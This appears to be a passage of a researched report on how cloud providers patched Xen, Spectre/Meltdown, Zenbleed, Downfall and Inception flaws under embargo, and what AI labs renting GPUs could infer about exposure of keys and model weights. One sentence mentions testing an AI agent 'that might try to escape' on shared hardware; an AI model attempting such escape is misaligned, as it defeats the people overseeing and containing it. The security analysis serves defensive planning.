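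Changes to server firmware and some changes to microcode are harder. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Maintenance Help Page* lists BIOS updates as an example of work that may require a scheduled event. Live migration can spare ordinary guests the interruption, as it did when Google prepared for Spectre and Meltdown in 2017. A GPU guest has to stop even if the provider replaces the host, so the provider must interrupt the job, as AWS did to some of its customers when it rebooted Xen hosts in 2014.

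How much work that interruption loses depends partly on how often the lab saves checkpoints. In many large training jobs, all the machines work in step, so stopping one host can halt the rest. Google Cloud's *Manage maintenance events for TPUs in managed capacity mode* recommends saving a checkpoint about every hour. An unexpected stop would then lose half an hour of work on average, or 4,000 GPU-hours for a job on 1,000 hosts with eight GPUs each.

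Most of this loss is avoidable with warning. Google gives 10 minutes' notice before stopping its A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra machines and 60 minutes' notice for most other GPU types, and saving a checkpoint takes seconds to minutes. Restarting can still be a problem because TPU jobs don't always resume automatically.

On AWS, a lab that stops its GPU machines for maintenance may also fail to get them back. Keinan (2026), in *Don't Lose Your GPUs During Maintenance*, warns that a stopped machine's capacity returns to a shared pool, where another customer may take it, and recommends reserving capacity. A lab without a reservation has a good commercial reason to delay a stop for as long as AWS allows, even if the stop is needed to patch a vulnerability.

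### What a week's delay costs

Providers usually patch in stages so that a bad update doesn't break everything at once. For updates that only pause a machine, Microsoft works through one fault domain (a group of hosts that could fail together) at a time and stops if it sees signs of trouble.

In a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 hosts, the provider patches hosts at an even rate over 14 days, and an attacker has a working exploit from day 0. The first host is exposed for almost no time and the last for 14 days, so the average exposure is 7 days and the total is 7,000 host-days. If the lab defers every host's maintenance by 7 days, the provider doesn't finish until day 21, the average doubles to 14 days, and the total doubles to 14,000 host-days.

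The result changes if the exploit appears later, perhaps because somebody studies the published fix. Let $N$ be the number of hosts, $T$ the length of the rollout, $d$ the deferral and $x$ the day the exploit appears. If $x$ falls during the rollout, a fraction $(T+d-x)/T$ of the hosts is still unpatched, and those hosts wait another $(T+d-x)/2$ days on average. The total exposure in host-days is therefore

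$$N\,\frac{(T+d-x)^2}{2T}.$$

With an exploit on day 10, the original rollout gives $1{,}000 \times 4^2/28 \approx 571$ host-days. Deferring it by a week gives $1{,}000 \times 11^2/28 \approx 4{,}321$. The table adds a third option, in which the lab saves its work and the provider patches the whole cluster in one stop on day 7:

| Schedule | Exploit from day 0 | Exploit from day 10 |
|---|---|---|
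| Evenly over days 0 to 14 | 7,000 host-days | 571 host-days |
| The same rollout, 7 days later | 14,000 host-days | 4,321 host-days |
| Every host on day 7 | 7,000 host-days | 0 host-days |

A week's delay adds fewer host-days in the second case (3,750 instead of 7,000), but it makes the exposure more than seven times as large. In both cases, a single stop on day 7 is no worse than the gradual rollout. It also interrupts the training job only once, while the gradual rollout could interrupt it on most days for two weeks.

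Google Cloud allows something close to this for TPUs, since a tenant can start pending maintenance on an entire reservation at once or update only the unused hosts first. A lab with enough spare machines could patch those, restart its job there from a checkpoint, and then patch the hosts it has just left. Spare accelerators are expensive, though, and few labs will keep a second cluster idle for this purpose.

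The average can also mislead, because an attacker may need only one host, such as one that holds a key for decrypting the stored weights. The lab then remains exposed until the provider patches the last host with such a key, and deferring maintenance by a week can move that date from day 14 to as late as day 21. A lab should therefore ask for early maintenance on those hosts, even if it defers maintenance on the rest.

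The danger of waiting also depends on who can run code on the host. If a training job fills whole servers, an attacker must first get into the lab's own virtual machine, so deferring a stop by a few days may be reasonable. Deferring is much harder to justify on a GPU server that the lab shares with other customers or uses to test an AI agent that might try to escape.

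## The Xen reboots of 2014 and 2015

In the last week of September 2014, AWS, the hosting company Rackspace and IBM's cloud, SoftLayer, told customers that they had to reboot many of their servers at short notice. They couldn't fully explain why, because all three used Xen and a flaw in it was under embargo until 1 October. Most hypervisor patches leave almost no public trace, but these reboots annoyed enough people that emails, blog posts and mailing-list arguments survive, from which one can work out roughly what tenants knew on each day.

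### The flaw

Jan Beulich, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, discovered the flaw (Xen advisory XSA-108, CVE-2014-7188). According to the Xen Project's *Improper MSR range used for x2APIC emulation* (2014), a hostile guest could use the flaw to crash the host or read data belonging to other guests or the hypervisor.

According to the Xen Project's *XSA-108*, the mistake was in Xen's imitation of an interrupt controller, the component that delivers urgent signals to a processor. Xen kept the imitated controller's registers in a buffer, but the check on reads had a limit four times too high, so a guest could read past the end of the buffer. The guest could read only four of every sixteen bytes in the next 12 kilobytes, about 3 kilobytes in all, and couldn't write anything there.

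The Xen Project called this "a relatively minor issue". The memory after the buffer most likely held unimportant Xen data, though it might have held another customer's passwords or keys. The small amount of data exposed supports the project's judgement. If a 32-byte encryption key had been there, the attacker would have got only 8 bytes of it, and a model's weights are far too large to leak this way.

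### The reboots, day by day

AWS began emailing affected customers on Wednesday 24 September. iTnews' *Amazon forced to reboot EC2 to patch Xen bug* quoted the email, which gave the reason only as "required host maintenance" and warned customers that they couldn't avoid the reboot by stopping and starting their machines or relaunching them. According to Rama's *AWS Reboot of EC2 Will Fix Xen Bug*, an AWS moderator later clarified that customers could stop and start a machine, but it might come back on an unpatched host.

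Relaunching a machine is normally a sensible response because the provider can place it on a patched host, as Securosis' *Why Amazon is Rebooting Your Instances* explained. But this time AWS didn't have enough patched hosts to guarantee that, according to the chief technology officer of RightScale, a cloud management company, quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *AWS to Reboot Instances Across Entire EC2 Cloud* (2014).

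By 8:41 that evening, Pacific time, somebody had guessed that the flaw was XSA-108. Loden (2014), in *AWS EC2 us-west-2 reboot*, passed the rumour on to a mailing list for network operators, warning that it was only a guess. The guess was easy to make because Xen's website publicly lists the numbers and dates of advisories still under embargo, and XSA-108 was due on 1 October, the day after AWS's maintenance windows ended.

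AWS confirmed part of this on 25 September, when Barr wrote in *EC2 Maintenance Update* that the work involved less than 10 per cent of the EC2 fleet and had to finish before a forthcoming Xen announcement. iTnews reported that a post by Barr had named XSA-108 and that AWS took the post down shortly afterwards. The surviving post doesn't mention XSA-108.

The reboots started at 02:00 UTC on 26 September, and AWS staggered them so that no two regions or zones went down together. AWS finished late on 30 September. On 1 October, just after the embargo ended, Barr's *EC2 Maintenance Update II* told customers which flaw it was.

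Rackspace learned of the flaw early that week, but its patch wasn't ready until the evening of Friday 26 September, when AWS had already been rebooting for most of a day. In a letter quoted by the trade publication DCD, its chief executive, Taylor Rhodes, later explained that Rackspace could start patching over the weekend with little warning, or wait until Monday and risk not patching every server before the flaw was made public. It chose the weekend. SiliconANGLE reported that the first emails went out at 9:20 on Friday night. Gluster's *All Rackspace servers getting rebooted on Sunday* (2014) reproduces the notice one tenant received, with reboots starting at 6 a.m. on Sunday. The work disrupted nearly 50,000 customers, about a quarter of Rackspace's total.

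SoftLayer told its customers on Sunday 28 September but was criticized for not starting to restart servers until about three hours after the flaw became public. It may have had an excuse, since it joined the predisclosure list on 29 September, according to Xen's records. It may also have believed, as some members of the list did, that the rules forbade patching during the embargo.

Smaller hosts could patch even later. Xperience Group's *[London] Xen Security Advisory (XSA-108)* (2014) is the status page of a British provider that wasn't yet on the list. The provider started patching that evening, after spending some time working out what the advisory meant for its servers.

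| Provider | Told customers | Started work | Position when Xen published on 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 24 September | 26 September | Finished the day before |
| Rackspace | 26 September | 28 September | Due to finish the day before |
| SoftLayer | 28 September | 1 October | Started about 3 hours later |
| Xperience Group | 1 October | 1 October | Started about 9 hours later |

RightScale surveyed about 450 of its users afterwards. According to ITPro Today's *AWS Users Weathered Cloud Reboot Better than Rackspace and SoftLayer* (2014), 5 per cent of the AWS users had at least an hour of downtime, compared with 13 per cent at Rackspace and 17 per cent at SoftLayer. The Rackspace and SoftLayer percentages represent only about nine and seven users, and AWS had rebooted only part of its fleet, so I wouldn't rank the providers on this evidence.

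The effect on customer loyalty may have mattered more to the providers. In the same survey, 10 per cent of AWS users, 20 per cent of Rackspace users and 29 per cent of SoftLayer users said they were less likely to stay. Providers therefore had a strong commercial reason to find a way to patch without reboots.

### Who hears before publication

Four kinds of organisation can join Xen's predisclosure list: public hosting providers, vendors of Xen-based systems, distributors of operating systems that support Xen, and large organisations that use it. Hosting providers and vendors of any size have been eligible since a rule change announced in the Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted* (2013). For organisations that only use Xen, the project's rule of thumb is at least 300,000 guests.

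The policy limits what members may tell their customers before publication, in much the same way the security team proposed in 2012. Since June 2014 it has also barred them from giving the CVE number, so the only identifier they can share is Xen's own advisory number.

The reboots prompted a rush of applications to join. Xen's change history records 27 new members between 26 September and 1 October 2014, including SoftLayer, Alibaba and the games company Zynga. The security team had to vet applicants during the embargo. A week later, it explained in the Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014) that it had turned away consultants, makers of add-ons such as control panels, and applicants who had only experimental Xen installations.

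According to that message, members had also read the rules differently. Some thought they could patch public servers during the embargo and did so, while others thought the policy prohibited it. Ian Jackson, a Xen developer, wrote that some people felt others had broken the embargo. He argued that members should be allowed to deploy patches as long as this gave no hint of the flaw's nature. Lars Kurth agreed, because a ban would put many more users at risk, but he worried that someone could work out a flaw by studying a patched system. He didn't think this applied to XSA-108, since a cloud customer can't inspect the hypervisor.

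The project settled the matter on 11 February 2015 by introducing the statement on deployment that its advisories now carry. The project expects to restrict patching only rarely, and providers may tell customers that a reboot is for security. Applications for the list became public, and members were allowed to share fixes with one another. Jackson had wanted sharing partly to help providers that get Xen from a software supplier and might otherwise be unable to test a fix in time.

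The length of the list remained contentious. In the Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014) thread, Matt Wilson wanted a much higher bar for membership, while another participant wanted to keep the list very broad. Each extra member can protect its customers sooner, but also adds to the risk that the details leak.

An AI lab that rents its machines almost certainly couldn't join today. It would have to qualify as a large user, and a cluster of 1,000 hosts with one guest each has only a third of one per cent of the guests required. It would also need public web pages showing that its own production services or software use Xen. Zynga presumably qualified as a large user. A lab that sold virtual machines to the public from its own Xen servers could apply as a hosting provider instead.

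Membership might not help much anyway. During a discussion about admitting national CERTs (government teams that coordinate responses to security incidents), a developer on the Xen Project mailing list asked what they would gain from knowledge they couldn't pass on to the people who needed to patch. A lab that can't patch its hosts is in a similar position, although it could move its keys or postpone a risky test. The list also covers only Xen. Google left it in 2018, AWS's newer machines use a hypervisor derived from KVM, and processor flaws such as Spectre have had separate embargoes.

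### The second round, in early 2015

Henderson (2015) reported on 27 February in *Another Xen Hypervisor Security Issue Pushes AWS, Rackspace to Reboot Cloud Servers* that AWS planned to reboot about 10 per cent of EC2 virtual machines by 10 March, when Xen would publish new advisories. At least one of the flaws was worse than XSA-108. The Xen Project's *Hypervisor memory corruption due to x86 emulator flaw* (2015) describes XSA-123, a bug that might have let a guest read other guests' data and perhaps run its own code in the hypervisor. Red Hat's *CVE-2015-2151 xen* (2015) dates from 25 February, so members of Xen's predisclosure list seem to have had about 13 days to prepare.

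AWS explained that it could already update most of its hosts live, but hadn't yet enabled this on some older hardware. Its engineers then extended live updating to nearly all of that hardware. The Register's *Xen bug latest* (2015) reports that on Monday 2 March, AWS announced that more than 99.9 per cent of its virtual machines would avoid a reboot. Before that weekend, roughly one in ten had been expected to need one.

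Customers in that small remainder also had more control over when to restart than in 2014, because AWS guaranteed that a machine restarted early would run on a patched host.

Linode, a smaller provider, had to reboot. Linode (2015) told customers on 27 February that it would reboot its Xen hosts around the clock from 2 to 9 March, in two-hour windows that could not be rescheduled. It finished about 30 hours before the vulnerability details were published. It rebooted its hosts again that October, and in December Linode and SoftLayer announced more urgent work, which Darrow (2015), in *Yikes! Cloud Users Should Prep For a New Wave of Security Fixes*, attributed to what looked like another Xen flaw.

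El Yandouzi's *Live update* (2024) reports that AWS has since extended live updating to replace the whole Xen hypervisor, and that it uses this method to deploy new versions across its fleet.

### Reboots as a warning

In 2014, an attentive tenant or attacker could learn a week before publication that Xen had a flaw serious enough to justify rebooting a cloud, when the details would appear, and probably the advisory's number. In *Xen Security Advisory*, a Rackspace customer commenting on McRee (2014) quoted a letter in which Rackspace complained that another provider had blamed Xen for its reboots and so put every user of the affected versions "at heightened risk". The complaint was reasonable, but Xen's own website already showed that an advisory was coming.

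The reboots were a poor guide to how severe the flaws were. Journalists and bloggers speculated about something on the scale of Heartbleed or Shellshock, both disclosed in 2014, and nobody who knew better was free to correct them. Xen later disclosed XSA-212, which could let a guest break out of its virtual machine. Linux Today's *Xen Patches Hypervisor Breakout Risk Without Breaking the Cloud* noted that this more dangerous flaw required no reboot of the public cloud. Whether customers notice a fix depends mainly on the provider's patching tools.

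Live patching spares tenants the interruption, but it also removes the only advance warning that most of them ever had.

### Which hosts were exposed

The public record gives the dates of the reboots, the rough number of machines rebooted and how much notice customers got, but it is much less clear about which hosts had been vulnerable. AWS rebooted under 10 per cent of its fleet in 2014, but the rest may have lacked the flaw or received a fix that needed no reboot. In 2015, The Register reported that the Xen flaws affected fewer than 10 per cent of EC2 machines. Yet AWS had said that over 99.9 per cent would receive the live update, which suggests that most of the fleet needed it. A tenant that got no reboot notice therefore couldn't assume that its host had never been vulnerable.

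AWS's formal notices don't settle the question. AWS's *XSA Security Advisory 108* (2014), published the day after the reboots finished, told customers that they "are not affected". The same day, Barr wrote that AWS had rebooted the machines to protect customers from the flaw. Both statements can be true only if "not affected" means not affected after patching.

Outsiders also can't be sure what else AWS installed. Bitdefender's *Reboot the cloud* suggests that a different Xen flaw, found by the company's own researchers, might have contributed to the 2014 reboots, and that AWS might have fixed several flaws at once.

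It is even harder to establish whether anyone exploited XSA-108. Henderson wrote that there were no reports of compromised data, but a guest that read a few kilobytes of stray memory would probably have left no trace for the victim to find, and Barr's posts mention no search for past attacks. SoftLayer's vulnerable hosts stayed unpatched for at least three hours after anyone could study the fix. Every provider's vulnerable hosts could have been exposed for much longer, because the flaw had been in Xen since version 4.1, released in 2011.

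## How clouds patched Spectre and Meltdown under embargo

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in the way most modern processors work, so they affected nearly every cloud server, whichever hypervisor it ran. Google, AWS and Microsoft had patched most of their hosts by the time the flaws became public on 3 January 2018. Unlike the Xen Project, the companies that kept the flaws secret had no published rules on who could be told early, and two committees of the US Congress later asked them to explain their choices.

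### How a processor leaks memory

Fetching data from main memory usually takes a processor more than 100 cycles. During that time, the processor predicts what the program will do next and runs those instructions early, a technique known as speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. But the discarded work still changes the cache, a small store of recently used data, and an attacker can detect the change because cached data is faster to read.

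Suppose the abandoned work reads location A when a secret bit is 0 and location B when it is 1. The attacker's program can then infer the bit by timing reads of both locations to find which one is in the cache. By repeating this, the attacker can read memory that the processor should have protected.

Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero, described three variants, the third of which, Meltdown, lets an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel it runs on. A guest that uses the processor's virtualization features has its own kernel, and none of its addresses map to the hypervisor's memory, so Meltdown mostly exposes the guest's own secrets. Other tenants on the same machine are at greater risk with containers, which share a kernel, and with Xen's older paravirtualized guests, which don't use those features and share an address space with the hypervisor.

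Spectre covers the other two variants. In variant 1, the processor predicts that a safety check will pass and reads memory beyond the permitted range before the check finishes. This works only if the target program contains a suitable piece of code. Horn hadn't found any existing code that was suitable, and relied on a Linux feature that lets users supply small programs to the kernel.

Variant 2 was the main threat to the boundary between guests. The processor bases its guesses partly on what ran earlier, so a hostile guest can influence the guesses the processor makes while running the hypervisor. From inside a KVM guest, Horn read the host kernel's memory at around 1,500 bytes a second. Preparation took 10 to 30 minutes on a host with 64 GiB of RAM. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) adds that an attacker could read the host's memory and then another guest's.

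At that rate, reading all 64 gibibytes would take about 530 days, and copying 140 gigabytes of model weights would take about three years. Once the attacker had found a 32-byte encryption key, reading it would take a fiftieth of a second. Horn thought the attack could be made faster, but keys were clearly at much greater risk than weights.

Providers and tenants both had to patch. A provider's fix stopped one guest from reading the memory of another guest or the hypervisor. The tenant had to update its own kernel to stop programs inside the guest from reading the kernel's memory or each other's, which matters to a lab that runs untrusted code in its guests.

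### Seven months of secrecy

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Project Zero reports the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm |
| September | Google starts deploying fixes for Meltdown and variant 1 |
| November | Hints of the flaws start to appear in public |
| December | Google finishes protecting its cloud against all three variants |
| 3 January 2018 | The flaws become public |
| 4 January | AWS says it has protected every EC2 machine |
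| 9 January | Planned date of disclosure |

Project Zero set the embargo after consulting the affected companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Project Zero normally publishes a flaw after 90 days, which would have been 30 August, but it agreed to wait until 9 January, 222 days after the first report.

The secret had started to come out well before then. Horn names ten people outside Project Zero who also reported the flaws before disclosure. Outside experts noticed that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw, and Reuters' *Intel did not tell U.S. cyber officials about chip flaws* mentions reports in The Register. Google published six days early because it thought the speculation was increasing the risk of an attack.

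### Where each cloud stood on 3 January

| Provider | Work done by 3 January | Work remaining | Effect on tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | All known variants | None on its hosts | No restarts |
| AWS | All but "a small single-digit percentage" of EC2 machines | Finished by the next afternoon | Maintenance notices for the remaining machines |
| Azure | "The majority" of its infrastructure | Reboots from 3:30 p.m. Pacific time | Forced restarts for the remaining machines |

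Google patched its cloud with the least disruption. Treynor Sloss (2018) said in *What Google Cloud, G Suite and Chrome customers need to know* that Google had used live migration to update it without maintenance windows. Its engineers had struggled with variant 2, and for several months they thought they would have to switch off the vulnerable processor features. Doing so slowed many applications considerably and made one program's speed depend on what else was running on the same core.

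Paul Turner, a Google engineer, then devised Retpoline, a way of compiling programs that prevents an attacker from controlling the processor's predictions about which instructions to run next. In *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance*, Treynor Sloss (2018) said that Retpoline had almost no effect on performance and that Google shared it with industry partners as soon as it was created.

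In *Processor Speculative Execution Research Disclosure* (2018), a bulletin dated 2:45 p.m. Pacific time, AWS gave the unpatched share of its EC2 fleet and promised to finish within several hours. Just under 25 hours later, it said the whole fleet was protected. If the unpatched share was 3 per cent and spread evenly, a lab with 1,000 virtual machines would have had about 30 on vulnerable hosts when the flaws became public.

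Azure's customers had the most disruption. During the embargo, Microsoft emailed them about host maintenance that might require reboots from 9 January. Finn's *Azure Schedules Maintenance & Downtime For January 9th* reproduces the email, which opens with a general line about "performance, security, and quality". Some customers could restart earlier, at a time they chose. Microsoft later ended that option and brought the forced reboots forward to the afternoon of 3 January, as it announced in *Securing Azure customers from CPU vulnerability*.

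The forced reboots had been due to start on the day of the planned disclosure, so some Azure hosts would probably have been vulnerable when the details came out even if the embargo had held. Microsoft's "majority" could mean anything from just over half of its infrastructure to nearly all of it, so the number of exposed tenants is unknown.

### Who heard late

Arm disclosed the vulnerabilities within 10 days to companies that design their own chips from its architecture, but only in January 2018 to companies that use its finished designs, according to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018). Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, explained that the second group didn't need to develop its own fixes.

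Smaller cloud providers seem to have learned of Spectre and Meltdown when the public did. Xen's predisclosure list is open to hosting companies of any size, but the embargo on these flaws had no list that a provider could apply to join. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reports that members of Congress complained about the number of companies "caught off guard".

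Leaving out small providers is hard to justify on technical grounds. Manion (2018) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* that the flaws posed the greatest risk to systems where several users run code, such as shared hosting. A small provider's servers fit that description as well as Google's. Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a university group that helps companies coordinate disclosures, and the companies hadn't told his group either.

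### What Congress asked

On 24 January 2018, the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the chief executives of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It asked how they had set up the embargo and why they had excluded hospitals, manufacturers and energy companies, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018).

The companies replied that they had followed standard industry practice. SecurityWeek reports that none of the seven told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's response team, before the flaws became public. Intel contacted US-CERT on the day of disclosure and saw no need to do so earlier because no hackers had exploited the flaws, according to IT Pro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. This reason is weak because companies usually keep a flaw secret only while they believe nobody is exploiting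 it, so under Intel's test the government would almost never get an early warning.

The Senate Commerce Committee sent its own letters to 12 organisations. Its chairman, John Thune, said only IBM reported contacting the US government before disclosure, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy*. At the committee's hearing on 11 July, senators were also annoyed that Intel had reportedly told Chinese customers about the flaws first, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

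The witness list in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018) helps explain why the public record contains little about clouds. The five witnesses were Kim, Manion, a government standards official, a university president and the head of a state cybersecurity centre. None came from Intel, a cloud provider or a cloud customer. Senator Bill Nelson thought the companies had patched the flaws reasonably well but asked "what about the next one?", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process*.

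Six days later, Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, wrote to CERT/CC to ask whether the disclosure process needed updating. *Tech vulnerability disclosure process is flawed, lawmakers warn* (Lynch, 2018) reports that they said in the letter that one company had informed CERT a month before disclosure. This is hard to reconcile with Manion's testimony, unless the company was IBM and it had told US-CERT.

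### What tenants could notice

Treynor Sloss said that Google received no support tickets about the updates. Tenants had learned from the Xen episode to expect a reboot with a serious fix, so after disclosure some of Google's customers worried that they weren't protected because nobody had asked them to reboot. Google's *Answering your questions about “Meltdown” and “Spectre”* explained that live migration made reboots unnecessary.

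Slower workloads were another possible clue. AWS said it had seen no "meaningful performance impact" for the overwhelming majority of workloads. Microsoft said most Azure customers shouldn't notice a change, but a few might have slower networking, which they could fix with a free feature. Manion told the Senate that busy servers slowed significantly and that some operators might need to buy more. Neowin's *Google's Meltdown and Spectre patch isn't slowing cloud systems* reported that Amazon had acknowledged a slowdown, which goes further than AWS's statement. None of these claims included a percentage, so a lab had to measure the effect on its own machines.

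Such a measurement would have been hard to interpret, because the tenant's own patch could also slow the machine. The main fix for Meltdown separates kernel memory from ordinary programs more strictly, so each request to the kernel takes longer. Google (2018) said the size of the slowdown depended on how often an application makes these requests. A slowdown that began before the tenant updated its kernel might indicate a host patch. Without a slowdown, the tenant could not tell whether the host had been patched, since Google had patched its whole fleet without customers noticing.

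Some of the fixes were faulty. Manion listed Intel microcode that made machines unstable, Windows updates that stopped some AMD systems from starting, and a Meltdown patch for older versions of Windows that let any user take complete control of the computer. He blamed the technical complexity and, in some cases, the lack of time to prepare.

By 12 January, AWS had switched off parts of Intel's new microcode on the platforms where it was seeing crashes, according to a version of its bulletin dated 5 March. In the same version, AWS says that no guest can read another guest's memory. Both statements may well be true, since Retpoline shows that software can protect against variant 2 without new microcode. But AWS didn't say what had replaced the parts it switched off, and a guest can't reliably check the host's microcode.

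AWS also said in the March bulletin that operating system patches couldn't adequately isolate programs from each other inside paravirtualized machines. It strongly encouraged customers who ran untrusted code on those machines to move to another type.

### Did the embargo protect tenants?

The companies mainly defended the secrecy by saying it protected the public from attacks on unpatched machines, and the dates mostly support this. If Project Zero had published on 30 August, after its usual 90 days, even Google wouldn't yet have begun to deploy its fixes. The only known remedy for variant 2 would probably have been to switch off processor features and accept the slowdown. Manion, whose organisation had not been told about the flaws in advance, still called the process "reasonably successful" because the large providers had protected so many users at once.

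It is less certain that the fixes arrived before any attacker knew of the flaws. Microsoft said it had no information that the flaws had been used to attack Azure customers, but Kim admitted that Arm couldn't detect whether anyone had exploited them. The flaws had been in processors for about 20 years, and if other researchers could find them independently in 2017, a well-funded attacker could have found them too. If such an attacker was already reading a host's memory, each month of the embargo prolonged the exposure.

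Critics object that the embargo favoured the largest companies. It did, partly because of how leaks work. If each of $n$ organisations has an independent probability $p$ of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each organisation told about a flaw has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent for 10 organisations and 63 per cent for 100. A few large clouds have most of the tenants, so telling them protects the most people for the least risk. Telling each smaller provider adds roughly the same risk and protects fewer people. But if companies always follow this logic, small providers will hear last, and their customers will have a good reason to leave.

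Keeping the list short didn't keep the flaws secret, because outsiders worked them out largely from patches that developers were preparing in the open. Manion thought the companies had leaned too far towards preventing leaks and could have told more people before disclosure. Telling smaller providers three weeks before the planned date, on 19 December, would have given them 15 days to prepare. Shorter notice might have been useless. Microsoft has a programme that warns certain governments five days before a disclosure, but Manion pointed out that this disclosure came six days early, so a warning timed to the planned date would have come too late.

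The other criticism is that tenants couldn't judge their own risk. A lab that knew about variant 2 could have moved its key services to dedicated hosts at any time in the 216 days before disclosure. But a provider couldn't have warned all its tenants and kept the flaw secret, because anyone with a credit card can become a tenant. A lab that already kept its key services on dedicated hosts wouldn't have needed the warning.

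### Embargoes on processor flaws since 2018

Arm changed its practice within months, after discussions with the Senate and House committees. When researchers found a fourth variant later in 2018, Arm sent its chief architect to Washington to brief the Department of Homeland Security before disclosure. It also told the affected users of its finished designs about a month ahead, instead of waiting until the flaw was public. Kim said Arm had since adopted a vulnerability-handling policy based on international standards.

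Large cloud providers still get time to patch flaws before the public hears about them. Google's engineers found a flaw called Reptar, and on the day Intel disclosed it in November 2023, Google announced that its customers were already protected.

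## What cloud bulletins said about Zenbleed, Downfall and Inception

When a processor flaw becomes public, tenants learn about their provider's response mainly from its security bulletin, a short notice on how the flaw affects its services. Zenbleed became public on 24 July 2023, and Downfall and Inception followed on 8 August. AWS and Google published bulletins on all three flaws, so it is fairly easy to compare what they told tenants and what they left out.

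### The three flaws

Zenbleed affects every AMD processor of the Zen 2 generation, including the "Rome" server chips. *Zenbleed*, by Ormandy of Google, traces the flaw to the vector registers, small stores inside the processor that programs use constantly, even to copy or compare text. Everything that runs on one physical core shares them. When the processor wrongly predicts that it should clear part of a register and then undoes this, old data can reappear, possibly from another program or virtual machine. Ormandy could read about 30 kb a second from each core, fast enough to catch passwords and keys as people log in. He reported the flaw to AMD on 15 May, 70 days before disclosure. The hosting company UpCloud says AMD released microcode when the flaw became public. UpCloud found no loss of server performance in its own tests.

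Downfall affects Intel processors, including the Skylake, Cascade Lake and Ice Lake processors in Azure's servers. IONOS's *Downfall* also lists Core processors from the sixth generation to the eleventh. The Gather instruction, which collects scattered data from memory, can leak old contents of the vector registers to another program on the same core. Help Net Security's *Downfall attacks can gather passwords, encryption keys from Intel processors* reports that Daniel Moghimi, who found the flaw, used it to steal encryption keys and data from the Linux kernel. According to LinuxSecurity, Intel released its fix on the day the flaw was publicly disclosed, nearly a year after it was privately reported. Early tests found that the fix slowed some programs by up to 39 per cent.

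Inception, also called RAS poisoning, affects AMD processors. RAS stands for return address stack, which the processor uses to predict where a program will continue when a function ends. An attacker who corrupts these predictions can make the processor leak data, much as in variant 2 of Spectre. AWS and Google had both installed fixes by 8 August. Neither company's bulletin gave the date of the private report or the fixes' effect on performance. The bulletins also didn't list the affected processor models, so a tenant couldn't tell from them which of its machines had the flaw.

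### The bulletins side by side

The AWS rows in this table come from AWS's *CVE-2023-20593* (2023) on Zenbleed, *CVE-2022-40982* (2023) on Downfall and *CVE-2023-20569* (2023) on Inception. The Google rows come from Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. The Azure row comes from a Microsoft employee's reply to a customer's forum question (Hoyer, 2023, *When will the Azure DC\*s machines with SGX get a firmware update*).

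| Flaw and provider | Date | Claim | Latest completion date the claim allows | Action asked of tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenbleed, AWS | 28 July | No risk between guests, by design; microcode also applied | 28 July | None |
| Zenbleed, Google | 24 July | Fixes already applied | 24 July | None |
| Downfall, AWS | 8 August | "Not affected"; microcode and software protect customers | 8 August | None |
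| Downfall, Google | 8 August | Patches already applied, except in five products | 8 August for the main fleet | None |
| Downfall, Azure | 14 August | Updates rolled out | 14 August for most customers | Apply the update, if they had suspended maintenance |
| Inception, AWS | 8 August | "Not affected"; microcode and software protect customers | 8 August | None |
| Inception, Google | 8 August | Fixes already applied | 8 August | Consider guest updates if running untrusted code |

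None of the three companies gave an actual completion date in these notices, and none mentioned whether anybody had exploited the flaws.

Azure is harder to compare. *Zenbleed*, by the cloud security company Wiz, lists Azure machine types that probably had Zen 2 processors, but says Azure had not yet published a bulletin on the flaw. On 9 August Microsoft added Inception to *KB4072698*, but that guidance is for customers who run their own Windows servers and doesn't cover Azure's hosts.

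### "Not affected"

AWS's claim about Zenbleed, which rests on the design of the Nitro hypervisor, is plausible. The flaw leaks data only between programs on the same physical core. Burstable machines are the only EC2 type whose guests share cores, and AWS listed none of them as affected. But a guest takes turns on its core with the hypervisor, so the claim also depends on the hypervisor leaving nothing useful in the registers.

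Nitro's separation of customers did not prevent leaks inside a single guest. Wiz pointed out that an attacker in one container might read data from other containers on the same machine. A lab that ran an untrusted agent in a container next to its own services therefore still needed the microcode update.

For Downfall and Inception, AWS was vaguer. It wrote that customers' data and machines "are not affected", then that microcode and software protect them. If the microcode was necessary, some hosts were vulnerable until AWS loaded it, and AWS didn't say when it did. As with AWS's notice on XSA-108, a lab should probably read "not affected" as "not affected now" unless the provider names the design feature that blocks the flaw.

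### "Already applied"

When a provider states that it has fixed all its hosts, the date of the bulletin is an upper limit on the date of the patch. For every host that the claim covers,

$$t_{\text{patch}} \le t_{\text{bulletin}}.$$

For Google's main fleet, this rules out exposure to attackers who first learned of these flaws from the public disclosure, but not to attackers who already knew about them. If somebody had a working Zenbleed exploit on 15 May, when Ormandy reported the flaw, a Google host patched on 24 July would have been exposed for 70 days, and one patched in May for at most 16. Google could truthfully have published the same bulletin in either case.

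An early patch was technically possible. Ormandy describes a processor setting that turns off the faulty feature without new microcode, though this may slow the processor. Google employed Ormandy, so it could have changed this setting across its fleet at any time after he found the flaw, but it hasn't said whether it did.

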